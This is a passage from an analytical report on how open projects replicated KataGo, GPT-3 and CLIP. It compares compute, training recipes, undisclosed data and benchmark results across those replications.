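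The compute multiplier thus depends heavily on the playing strength at which it is measured. Wu chose the cautious figure of 5 as his headline number because it applied at the strongest level he could reach.

A second run in May and June 2019 lasted 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. According to the KataGo project's history, this run passed the February run after three and a half days, with further improvements and much better hyperparameters. It finished slightly stronger than ELF's final network. In the later version of his paper, Wu reported three 400-game matches against ELF. With 1,600 simulations per move, KataGo won 239 games, a lead of 69 ± 36 Elo (two standard deviations). In two matches with a fixed time per move, it won 246 and 254 games, leads of 81 and 96 Elo with similar margins of error. All three leads are small but larger than the sampling error.

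Wu estimated that KataGo used about 50 times less compute than ELF. To find out where the reduction came from, he removed one technique at a time in shorter runs and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

- Varying the depth of search (1.37 times). A game provides many examples of good moves but only one result, so the network's evaluation is short of data. Shallower searches would produce more games, but they teach the network less about which moves to choose. Early in training, KataGo searches 600 simulations on a random quarter of moves and 100 on the rest, and it trains only on the positions it searched deeply. The average is 225 simulations, so the same compute produces about 2.7 times as many games as a constant 600, while two-thirds of it still goes into deep searches.
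- Forced exploration (1.25 times). AlphaZero adds random noise to its first guesses so that it sometimes tries unexpected moves, but it may drop such a move before finding out that it is good. KataGo guarantees each move it tries at least $\sqrt{2 P N_{total}}$ simulations, or about five for a move with a probability of 2% in a 600-simulation search. It then subtracts the simulations it would not have chosen freely, so that the network doesn't learn to play the bad moves among them.
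- Global pooling (1.60 times). Each layer of AlphaZero's network combines information only from neighbouring points. At several places in KataGo's network, a special layer calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. This helps with fights whose outcome depends on threats elsewhere.
- Predicting the opponent's reply (1.30 times). The network learns to predict the next move as well as its own. KataGo never uses this prediction in play, but making it improves what the network learns from each game.
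- Predicting ownership and score (1.65 times). The network also predicts who will own each point at the end and by how much the winner will win. When KataGo loses a game because some stones died, this tells the network which stones they were. A bare loss would leave it to guess.
- Go-specific knowledge (1.55 times). The network receives facts such as how many empty points surround a group of stones and whether a ladder will capture it. A few shortcuts also end finished games sooner.

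The ladder input supplies directly what ELF's network struggled to learn, at the price of some of AlphaZero's generality.

### From 9 times to 50

Multiplying the six factors gives

$$1.37 \times 1.25 \times 1.60 \times 1.30 \times 1.65 \times 1.55 \approx 9.1$$

or 5.9 without the Go-specific knowledge. That leaves a factor of about 5.5 between the measured techniques and the claimed 50.

Part of the gap in compute between ELF and KataGo comes from how one counts ELF's compute, and part from a training schedule that may have been longer than necessary. Facebook took its final model from batch 1.29 million of 1.5 million, about 13.8 days into the run, which makes about 27,500 GPU-days. KataGo used at most 532, so the ratio is 52. Counting ELF's whole run would raise it to 60. But Tian and colleagues noticed afterwards that half as many batches at each learning rate might have given similar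 strength. With that schedule, ELF would have needed about 16,000 GPU-days, and the ratio would fall to 30.

Another part of the difference comes from network size. ELF used a 20-block network from the first day. KataGo began with a 6-block network and moved to larger ones as it improved. Wu took this idea from Leela Zero, and his six factors don't include it. By his rule for estimating computation, running the largest network takes about 24 times as much as running the smallest. If KataGo had played all its games with the largest network, its 19 days would have become about 51, or 2.7 times as long. This estimate overstates the saving somewhat, because a larger network would have learned more from the early games and needed fewer of them.

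The six techniques, the shorter schedule and the smaller networks together give a factor of about 42, which is close to 50 given how rough the estimates are. Tuning and bug fixes could easily account for the rest. Better tuning and other improvements roughly halved the time KataGo needed to reach its February strength. ELF was set back somewhat early in its run, when its network overrated White's chances and Black resigned too soon.

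The product of 9.1 is uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from changes to language models, the result was far larger than the gain from making all the changes together. Wu's method can instead underestimate gains. If two techniques do similar work, removing either one has little effect because the other makes up for it. The factors also change during training. In the February tests, removing global pooling made KataGo learn faster at first and fall behind later.

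The figure rose from 5 to 50 mostly because Wu compared the February run with Leela Zero and the June run with ELF. His later estimate against Leela Zero was at least 10, which he called conservative. Leela Zero is an imperfect baseline. Bugs slowed its early training, which inflates KataGo's measured advantage, but Wu also left out the compute used to generate the ELF games that Leela Zero had trained on, which reduces it.

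### Secrets and slack

The three projects show that DeepMind's published method was enough for superhuman Go. Leela Zero and ELF both reached that level despite having to guess at undisclosed settings. How long this took depended largely on compute, since ELF needed nine days on 2,000 GPUs to reach a level that took Leela Zero's volunteers many months.

KataGo also shows that DeepMind's recipe was far from efficient. DeepMind wanted a method that needed no knowledge of a game beyond its rules, and with thousands of chips it had little reason to reduce compute. KataGo's team had only 28 GPUs, so it had more reason to, and its efficiency gains were far larger than those the ELF ablations suggest would come from knowing the missing settings.

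This makes it harder to judge an undisclosed detail's value from a replication's results. In February 2019 KataGo did not use DeepMind's rule that an untried move counts as a loss. Another open-source project, MiniGo, had found that the rule led to deeper searches and seemed to help learning, but Wu had not yet had a chance to test it. With position values scaled from −1 to 1, KataGo's exploration constant was 1.1, less than half of AlphaZero's equivalent value of 2.5. KataGo still learned much faster than Leela Zero. The right settings may have helped, but their effect was too small to stand out against Wu's improvements.

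KataGo's next run, from December 2019 to June 2020, was between 1.5 and 2 times more efficient than the June 2019 run. It surpassed that run's strength in about two weeks and finished more than 700 Elo ahead. Since then, volunteers have supplied the computers, as they did for Leela Zero, which had its last release in April 2019. As of 2024, KataGo was winning more than 80% or 90% of its games against various older benchmark programs, even when they had much more computing power. Its developers were still releasing new versions in August 2026.

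## Open reproductions of GPT-3

Copies of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, show how well a whole training recipe worked, but rarely which part of it mattered. The teams that made them could not remove one technique at a time and measure the effect, because each full-size run took too much compute. Meta's copy occupied 992 GPUs for about a month, and Meta trained it at full size once. KataGo's developer could test techniques individually because a short training run in Go took little compute.

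GPT-3 predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. OpenAI's researchers found that a large enough predictor could do many tasks without special training if the prompt contained an instruction or a few worked examples. They trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (weights), and "GPT-3" usually means the largest.

### What OpenAI disclosed

The GPT-3 paper gave away more than its reputation suggests. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the number of layers (96) and their width, the batch size, the learning rate and its schedule, and the optimizer settings. They said that the design was GPT-2's, except that some layers look back at only part of the preceding text. They also showed how they estimated the training compute. Each parameter takes about six arithmetic operations per token, and they trained on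 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times 174.6 \text{ billion} \times 300 \text{ billion} \approx 3.14 \times 10^{23}$$

They listed the training data by source, and how often the model saw each one:

| Source | Tokens available (billions) | Share of training | Passes over the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages), filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (linked web pages) | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
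| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

They even described the filter. A simple classifier learned to tell curated text from raw web pages and gave each page a score $s$, with high scores for pages that resembled the curated text. OpenAI kept a page if a random draw from a Pareto distribution exceeded $1 - s$. With the setting they published, this works out to

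$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

so the filter kept about 42% of pages that scored 0.9, 2.6% of those that scored 0.5, and one in 500 of those that scored 0. They then removed near-duplicate documents, which shrank the data by about 10%.

An outsider could write the same filter but could not get the same data. OpenAI never identified Books1 and Books2, which made up 16% of the training mix, and it included its own web books in the classifier's examples of good text. It did not release the filtered dataset, the training code or the weights, and sold access to the model through an API, an online service that returns the model's output. Cottier notes that OpenAI also did not explain its software for spreading the training over many GPUs. Most of the copies used Megatron-LM, a free code library from Nvidia researchers, for this.

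GPT-3's training data accidentally included passages that also appear in the benchmarks. Brown and colleagues tried to delete these passages, but a bug made the deletion fail on long documents such as books. By the time they found the bug, they could not afford to retrain the model, so they left the worst-affected benchmarks out of the paper.

### EleutherAI and GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, formed in July 2020 to make a public copy of GPT-3. Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper on its history. On its project page, EleutherAI said it would "replicate a GPT-3 sized model and open source it to the public".

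EleutherAI's volunteers built their own dataset, the Pile, from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, court opinions and chat logs. They trained models with 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters on it, and in February 2022 released the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its new hardware, lent them 96 GPUs for free.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) could not afford to search for good training settings for their 20-billion-parameter model, so they took them from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. They write in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they chose a learning rate between those of OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models, which were $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ and $0.6 \times 10^{-4}$. The paper gives the rate as $0.97 \times 10^{-5}$, about a tenth of the intended value and almost certainly a misprint. Anyone who copied that number from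 the paper instead of the released code would have trained their model far too slowly.

Among other changes, they altered how the model represents the position of a word, how it splits text into tokens, and the data. They concluded that their borrowed settings were "almost certainly" no longer optimal and perhaps never had been. One change was a coding oversight that they noticed too late to restart training, although small experiments later suggested it made no difference.

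Much of EleutherAI's work was engineering that it could not have learned from a paper. In its account of the period, EleutherAI describes a long wait during the global GPU shortage, two weeks of trial and error with an unfamiliar type of network connection, and a training run that crashed more than once because nobody had moved old checkpoints (saved copies of the model) off a full disk.

GPT-NeoX-20B used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, so nobody expected it to match the largest GPT-3 model. A more informative comparison is with FairSeq, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. GPT-NeoX did better on 22 of 32 evaluations, worse on four and about the same on six. Its worst result was on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. Black and colleagues first blamed the code and technical text in the Pile. But GPT-NeoX beat FairSeq on LAMBADA, a similar test, by about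 the same margin as it lost on HellaSwag, and they called the HellaSwag result "largely inexplicable". They thought the training data was almost certainly the biggest known unknown in any comparison with GPT-3.

The volunteers also learned that the scoring method can easily outweigh a difference between models. Each question in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, has four lettered answers, and the usual method checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. When EleutherAI compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, scores rose about as much as they would if a model were scaled from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. EleutherAI also announced at first that GPT-NeoX was worse than FairSeq on standard tests, because of a bug in the code that merged the pieces of the model, and people still repeated this long after the correction.

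Cottier correctly counts GPT-NeoX as a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3, but that doesn't show that EleutherAI could not have gone further. After the release, several leaders left for new employers, and some founded an AI safety company, Conjecture. By the end of 2022, other organisations had released models as large as GPT-3, and EleutherAI decided that researchers no longer depended on it for large models. It turned to studying how models work, which its members say had always been the plan. EleutherAI lacked the compute for a 175-billion-parameter model in early 2022, but after that it also had less reason to seek that much compute.

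### OPT-175B and its logbook

In May 2022, Meta published OPT-175B, a model meant to match GPT-3's size and performance (Zhang, Roller et al., *OPT*, 2022). Meta released the code and a day-by-day logbook of the training, and gave researchers the weights on request.

Zhang and colleagues copied most of OpenAI's settings. For the largest model, however, their peak learning rate was $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, twice OpenAI's, and their batches were smaller, at 2 million tokens instead of 3.2 million. The loss repeatedly shot up during training, and each time they restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. They also tightened gradient clipping, switched to a newer version of Megatron, and tried a simpler optimizer, which they abandoned when progress stalled. A high learning rate often causes this kind of instability, but they did not test whether OpenAI's value would have avoided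 it.

Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts during the two months of training OPT-175B, and the team estimates more than 70 automatic ones. They suspect other developers leave such episodes out of their papers because nobody can afford to rerun a model of this size to find out which emergency repair helped. The same applies to their own run, so their logbook records the changes they made but not how much each one helped.

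OPT's training data also differed from GPT-3's. The OPT team used about 180 billion tokens of text from news, books, web pages, Reddit comments and parts of the Pile. They removed near-duplicates, which they found the Pile "particularly full" of, and left out parts of the Pile that seemed to destabilise training in a small model. OpenAI's table implies that GPT-3 saw about 240 billion different tokens in training, so OPT had at least a quarter less distinct text to learn from.

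Zhang and colleagues compared OPT with GPT-3 on 16 standard tasks, using OpenAI's prompts. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and fell behind on three, and results on the rest were erratic. Zhang and colleagues left two tasks out of the average because one model or the other seemed to have an unfair advantage on them. They describe OPT's average with examples in the prompt as similar to GPT-3's in one passage and as lagging behind it in another.

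*OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* reports that running GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's API did not reproduce the score OpenAI had published on one reading-comprehension task. So part of OPT's apparent deficit on that task comes from undisclosed details of the test, not of the model.

The effects of the choice of data are clearest outside the standard tasks. OPT was much better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.76 against 0.35 in one version of the test, but it produced more toxic text. Zhang and colleagues attribute both results partly to the unmoderated Reddit comments in its training data. They add that OpenAI may have put safety controls on the API version of GPT-3, which would also affect the comparison.

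BLOOM followed a few months later. The AI company Hugging Face started the project, hundreds of volunteers joined, and French state research agencies provided computing time worth about $3.4 million. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, but its developers trained it on dozens of languages and did not aim for a replica. It is poor evidence about what OpenAI withheld, because a weaker score on an English benchmark could come from a worse training recipe or from the large share of training in other languages.

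### What it cost to copy GPT-3

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities remains the most detailed attempt to explain why replicating GPT-3 took so long. He dates the first successful explicit replication to OPT-175B, 23 months after OpenAI's paper, and compares the two projects as follows, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
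| Compute for the whole project | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The whole-project figures are rough. Cottier assumed that a project needs about three times the compute of its final run (range two to five), based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. EleutherAI spent only about a third of its compute for GPT-NeoX on preliminary work, although its members had already practised on similar smaller models.

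The sevenfold drop in the cost of the final run came mostly from cheaper arithmetic operations, so it is not a compute multiplier. OPT had the same number of parameters as GPT-3 and a similar training schedule, so it needed about as many operations. Meta's GPUs had a peak speed 2.5 times that of OpenAI's and cost about the same to rent. By the two companies' figures, Meta used 47% of its GPUs' peak speed and OpenAI used 21%. Together these differences make each operation about 5.6 times cheaper.

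Cottier concludes that compute was the main bottleneck to reproducing GPT-3 and talent the second, while data and algorithmic insights were minor. He estimates that an average project of this kind spends 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, and 31 times as much as it would cost to collect GPT-3's raw dataset. He found 13 models that had about GPT-3's design and at least a third of its compute. He is 85% confident that all of those made public came from companies that work on machine learning and have more than $10 million, or from their partnerships with universities or governments.

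Compute and talent can partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI companies could have replicated GPT-3. With $10 million, which would have paid for more failed runs, four people with two years of combined relevant experience might have succeeded.

He also guessed how much time and money particular disclosures were worth:

| Detail | OpenAI's choice | Cottier's estimate of the effect |
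|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Published | Saved a replicator 8% of total compute cost (1%–20%), and EleutherAI about two weeks |
| Training code | Withheld | Cost EleutherAI two months (one to six) and Meta two weeks (one to six) |
| Dataset and the code to prepare it | Withheld | Cost EleutherAI four weeks (one to ten) |

If these guesses are roughly right, the withheld code and data account for about three of the 21 months EleutherAI took to release GPT-NeoX, and for only a small part of Meta's 23. Meta's project took 78 days, and Meta published about four months after training ended, so about 16 of the 23 months had passed before the project started.

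### Testing the ranking

Cottier's ranking applies to teams that had already decided to build such a model. For the richest companies, he thinks the bottleneck was realising how useful GPT-3-like models were and how predictably they improved with scale. DeepMind had been scaling up language models before GPT-3 and finished a better one, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Google had at least as many resources but did not clearly surpass GPT-3 until PaLM in 2022. Cottier believes Google had paid less attention to scale. So the most valuable information may have been the result itself, which OpenAI published, although Cottier guesses someone else would have found it within about six months.

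A bigger problem is that he measured the importance of data by what it costs to acquire. Data that is cheap to collect can still make a model much worse if a team chooses it badly. We could judge whether that happened by how good the copies were, but there is little evidence that they matched the original.

Cottier calculated that OPT's accuracy was about 2% below GPT-3's on average, over 14 benchmarks for which Meta reported both models. This only just met his threshold for a replication, which he had chosen partly because Meta called the two models comparable. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. For lack of time, he didn't change his figure of 23 months to the first explicit replication, which would be longer by a stricter standard.

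Meta had enough compute and an experienced team, so if OPT fell short, the reason must lie mostly in its recipe. There are several candidates, and the copies do not separate them:

- **Data quality.** Zhang and colleagues found that PaLM outperformed other models even after allowing for its size, and guessed that Google had used better and more varied data. OpenAI showed its model the sources it trusted most two or three times and most of the filtered web pages not at all.
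- **Duplicates.** Other researchers had reported that removing repeated text improves a model. EleutherAI kept the duplicates in the Pile, trained on some text more than once, and saw no harm, but Black and colleagues were reluctant to rely on this because so many others had found the opposite. Since Meta did remove duplicates, they cannot explain OPT's results.
- **Training instability.** Meta's emergency cuts to the learning rate changed the schedule it had planned. The loss on held-out text responded visibly to these cuts, but there was no uninterrupted run to compare with.

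A second run of OPT with one of these changed would have settled the matter, for another $1.7 million or so each time.

### A smaller model on more text

In March 2022, shortly before Meta published OPT, DeepMind's researchers showed that OpenAI's recipe had been wasteful. They trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

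$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant is the error that no model of this kind can remove, the middle term falls as the model gets bigger, and the last falls as it sees more text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

$$L \approx 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00$$

GPT-3 was thus losing about four times as much from too little text as from too few parameters. Since compute is roughly $6ND$, Cottier looked for the cheapest combination with the same predicted loss. It was a model of 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens:

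$$L \approx 1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17 = 2.00$$

This takes $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a third of what GPT-3 used. Cottier estimated the cost of the final run at about $0.3 million for a developer with its own hardware, or $1 million in the cloud, at 2022 prices. The factor of three is only a guide, because the formula predicts loss on DeepMind's data, and two models with the same loss can still differ on particular tasks.

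DeepMind tested the idea directly with Chinchilla, a smaller model than Gopher trained on more text with the same amount of compute, and it clearly outperformed Gopher. EleutherAI had already happened to train at a similar ratio of text to model size. The loss was still falling when its run reached the end of the Pile, so the volunteers kept training and ended up with about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio DeepMind found to be optimal.

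As in Go, the original developers had missed a way to use much less compute, and replicators could not have found it by recovering the withheld details. The Chinchilla result also changes Cottier's ranking. It cuts the compute needed by a factor of three but raises the text needed by a factor of four, which makes it harder to treat data as a minor input.

Meta's LLaMA models, released in February 2023, came close to testing this. The 13-billion-parameter version, trained on a trillion tokens, was nearly the model that Cottier's calculation calls for, and it beat GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks that Meta reported. Meta used only publicly available data, so OpenAI's unidentified books were not necessary for GPT-3's performance. But LLaMA also had a better architecture and two more years of published research behind it, so the result does not show how well Meta would have done in 2020 with the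 same public text.

### Open weights and open recipes

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and settings, which outsiders need to change one of them and train again. GPT-NeoX-20B was an early fully open model. EleutherAI later made such experiments easier with Pythia, a family of models from 19 million to 13 billion parameters, released in December 2022 for studying how models develop during training. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models and the Marin project, which began at Stanford, have since done the same with much stronger models.

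Evidence from companies that disclose less points to compute as the main source of improvement. Robotics and Automation News reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided the improvement in benchmark results between compute, algorithmic progress shared across the industry, techniques specific to one developer, and details specific to one model. Compute explained most of it, and proprietary techniques much less. This supports Cottier's ranking with a far larger sample. But if a technique began as one company's secret and then spread, the analysis would probably count it as shared progress, so the study may understate the value of techniques while they were secret.

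## CLIP and its undisclosed training data

CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in early 2021, allows a cleaner test of how much the training data alone matters, which the copies of GPT-3 could not show. OpenAI published the method and released the weights but kept the 400 million training examples private. Outsiders could train the same design for equally long on other data, then run both models on the same tests.

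They also had enough computing power to repeat the experiment. An open project used about 47,000 GPU-hours to train one of the larger CLIP designs, while Meta used roughly 700,000 in a month to train OPT-175B.

### How CLIP learns and how researchers test it

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them on batches of 32,768 images with their captions. Training raises the similarity $s_{ii}$ between each image and its own caption, and lowers the similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and every other caption $j$ in the batch. With $N$ pairs in the batch and a learned scale $\tau$, the loss is

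$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The usual test is zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes without any training on that task. For ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the tester writes a caption such as "A photo of a crane." for every class. CLIP picks the class whose caption vector is closest to the image's. Radford and colleagues found that adding "A photo of a" to the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 phrasings added another 3.5. Differences in wording could therefore be larger than most of the gaps between CLIP and its copies, but because the weights were public, outsiders could test every model with the same captions.

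Radford and colleagues described the data in a few sentences. They searched public internet sources for images whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each query. According to a footnote, the queries came from common words and word pairs in English Wikipedia, titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and the entries of WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. The researchers did not name the sources they searched or release the list of queries.

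### OpenCLIP: filtering the web with OpenAI's model

The non-profit group LAION built the first public substitute by a different method. Its volunteers collected image-text pairs from the web archive Common Crawl and used OpenAI's released CLIP to score the similarity between each image and its text. For LAION-400M, they discarded every pair that scored below 0.3, according to *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024). LAION-2B, a later set of 2.3 billion English pairs, used a threshold of 0.28.

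Filtering LAION's data with CLIP is a mild form of distillation, because the filter passes on some of what CLIP learned from OpenAI's private data. A copy of CLIP trained on LAION's data therefore doesn't show what outsiders could have done if OpenAI had released nothing.

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained CLIP models on these datasets with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of the training code. They used OpenAI's three main transformer designs for the image network, B/32, B/16 and L/14, listed here by increasing compute. On LAION-400M, with the same amount of training as OpenAI's models, theirs trailed on ImageNet by 0.4, 1.3 and 2.8 points. The smallest gap may be noise, since two identical B/32 runs differed by 0.4 points.

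Retrieval, which means finding the right image for a caption, gave the opposite result. The L/14 model trained on LAION-400M ranked the right image in its top five for 68.4% of captions from the COCO dataset, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's.

Cherti and colleagues then fitted a power law, $E = \beta C^{\alpha}$, to the error $E$ at different amounts of training compute $C$. A more negative $\alpha$ means that error falls faster as compute increases.

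| Test | $\alpha$, OpenAI's models | $\alpha$, open models | Fall in error per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.16 | −0.11 | 10% against 7% |
| COCO retrieval | −0.05 | −0.08 | 3% against 5% |
| Flickr30K retrieval | −0.10 | −0.19 | 7% against 12% |

"Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning" suggests that training data may explain why OpenAI's CLIP models improve faster with scale on ImageNet classification, while models trained on LAION improve faster on retrieval. OpenAI took some of its search queries from WordNet, which also supplied ImageNet's classes, so its search may have favoured the kinds of object that ImageNet tests. LAION's filter favoured captions that describe their images closely, which is what retrieval needs. The explanation is plausible, but the trend for OpenAI was fitted to very few models, and nobody outside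 OpenAI could train more on the same data.

### MetaCLIP: rebuilding the search

In *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), Xu, Xie and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, followed the few sentences OpenAI had published about how it collected CLIP's training data. Their procedure has three steps and does not use CLIP to filter the data.

1. They rebuilt the list of 500,000 entries. It has 86,654 from WordNet, 251,465 words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, 100,646 word pairs and 61,235 article titles. OpenAI had not given its cut-offs for word pairs and titles, so they chose values that brought the total to 500,000. They could not find Wikipedia's search volumes either, and used page views from 26 random days instead.
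2. They kept a pair only if its caption contained an entry from the list. About half of the English pairs passed, which left 1.6 billion pairs with 3.5 matches each on average. Captions such as "control_14ct" dropped out.
3. They limited how many pairs each entry could bring in. If an entry matches $n_e$ captions and the cap is $t = 20{,}000$, it selects each of them with probability $\min(1, t/n_e)$. A pair stays if at least one of its entries selects it, so

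$$P(\text{keep}) = 1 - \prod_e \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{t}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

Four invented captions illustrate the effect. The example uses the counts Xu and colleagues found and ignores any other entries the captions might match.

| Caption | Matching entries and their counts | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|
| photo | photo (54 million) | 0.04% |
| photo of a street in Tokyo | photo, of, a, in (50 to 121 million each), street (1 million), Tokyo (713,000) | 4.9% |
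| photo of Spokane | photo, of, Spokane (53,000) | 38% |
| photo of bandages | photo, of, bandages (12,000) | 100% |

The rarest entry a caption matches largely determines whether it is selected, and common words have almost no effect. Only 16,000 of the 500,000 entries had more than 20,000 matches, but they accounted for about 95% of all matches, so they would dominate the data without a cap. With each entry capped at 20,000 captions, those 16,000 entries contribute about 320 million selections and the rest about 250 million. Many captions are selected more than once, so the selections cover about 400 million distinct pairs, the size of OpenAI's dataset.

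Xu and colleagues then trained the B/32 design on different versions of the data, using OpenAI's training settings each time. Random English pairs gave 57.4% on ImageNet. Requiring a match with the list raised this to 60.8%, and adding the cap raised it to 65.5%, which beat OpenAI's 63.4%. Training on all 1.6 billion matching pairs without a cap gave 61.9%, so the full set did worse than a balanced selection a quarter of its size.

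The exact cap hardly mattered. Caps of 15,000 and 35,000 gave 65.5% and 65.4%, and slightly lower averages over 26 tests. The source of the list mattered more. When Xu and colleagues built a list from the most frequent terms in the captions, results were worse because misspellings and other poor text got in. OpenAI's footnote about Wikipedia and WordNet was therefore a valuable disclosure.

The replication, called MetaCLIP, also beat OpenAI's model with the two larger designs, by 2.5 points for B/16 and 0.7 for L/14. But it did not reproduce OpenAI's training data. The L/14 version was 13 points better than OpenAI's at recognising bird species and 15 points worse at reading handwritten digits.

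### DataComp: the same training on many datasets

In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) made data selection a competition. They published links to 12.8 billion image-text pairs and fixed the training code and compute, so contestants could change only which pairs to train on. Their own best selection, DataComp-1B, kept the 1.4 billion pairs that were among the 30% OpenAI's CLIP scored highest and whose images resembled something in ImageNet.

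An L/14 model trained on this selection reached 79.2% on ImageNet, 3.7 points above OpenAI's model. The filter inflates that score because it picks images similar to those in the test. Training with the CLIP filter alone gave 76.4%, and training with no filter gave 72.3%.

They also tried balancing the data by sorting 128 million images by the objects in them and drawing equally from every group, which meant repeating images from rare groups many times. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.6% to 3.8% in these small runs. They suspect that copies of the same image often landed in one batch, where the loss treats them as mismatched. Xu and colleagues avoided this because they thinned out common entries and never repeated rare ones.

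The table compares the main datasets by ImageNet accuracy, in percent. Every model was trained on about 13 billion pairs, counting repeats, except those in the last row, which were trained on 34 billion.

| Training data | Distinct pairs | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 0.4 billion | 63.4 | 68.3 | 75.5 |
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 62.9 | 67.0 | 72.8 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.4 billion | 65.5 | 70.8 | 76.2 |
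| MetaCLIP, from a larger pool | 1 billion | 67.3 | 72.4 | 79.0 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 69.2 | 73.5 | 79.2 |
| LAION-2B, longer training | 2.3 billion | 66.5 | 70.2 | 75.2 |

### How much of the gap was data

Better data selection was enough to close the whole gap with CLIP on ImageNet, using no more pairs or compute than OpenAI had. MetaCLIP is the best evidence for this, because Xu and colleagues copied OpenAI's settings and did not use its model to filter their data. They matched CLIP without knowing the details OpenAI withheld, such as its sources and cut-offs. Using the details it published, the query list and the cap on pairs per query, raised accuracy by about eight points over random English pairs for the smallest model.

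Without better data selection, Cherti and colleagues needed nearly six times as many distinct pairs and 2.6 times as much training to bring the L/14 design within 0.3 points of OpenAI's model. OpenAI's data therefore gave a compute multiplier of roughly 2.6 over LAION's on ImageNet. On COCO retrieval the multiplier would be below 1, since LAION's data already gave better results at equal compute.

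The multiplier of 2.6 may be too high, because some of LAION's deficit could come from training. Cherti and colleagues got 73.1% when they trained an L/14 model on LAION-2B for 13 billion pairs. Gadre and colleagues got 75.7% with the same design, data and amount of training. The settings they report are similar, apart from one optimizer constant and a slightly larger batch. This unexplained 2.6-point difference is almost as big as the 2.8-point gap between LAION-400M and OpenAI's data. Adding 2.6 points to LAION's score would not correct the comparison, because OpenAI's model might have gained from the newer settings too.

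The pool that a team selects from also matters. When Xu and colleagues applied their procedure to Gadre's pool, an L/14 model trained on the resulting billion pairs scored 76.7%, against 79.0% for one trained on a billion pairs from their own pool. They suspect that the software that built Gadre's pool dropped any image whose address did not begin with "http", which excluded many well-made websites. Even though the pool was public, this small choice in its construction may have lowered later users' scores by more than two points.

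### Open models in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, and most replications still use LAION's datasets, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Researchers no longer need OpenAI's data to match the original model, though. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports the ImageNet accuracy of B/16 models as 68.3% for CLIP, 72.4% for MetaCLIP, 76.2% for Google's SigLIP and 78.2% for its successor, SigLIP 2.

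Google's models, like OpenAI's CLIP, are open-weight but not fully open. *Modeling Caption Diversity in Contrastive Vision-Language Pretraining* (2024) reports that SigLIP was trained on a private set of 10 billion pairs and processed 40 billion in all, counting repeats, about three times as many as CLIP. SigLIP also uses a different loss function, so its lead over the models in the table above does not show how much Google's data helped.

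Meta's newer MetaCLIP 2 does better than SigLIP 2 in some settings. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports higher scores for it in English, French, German, Spanish and Chinese, with the narrowest lead in English (50.9 against 47.5). ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict such differences. *OV-Stitcher* (2026) reports that CLIP models with higher ImageNet accuracy are not always better when used to label the regions of an image.

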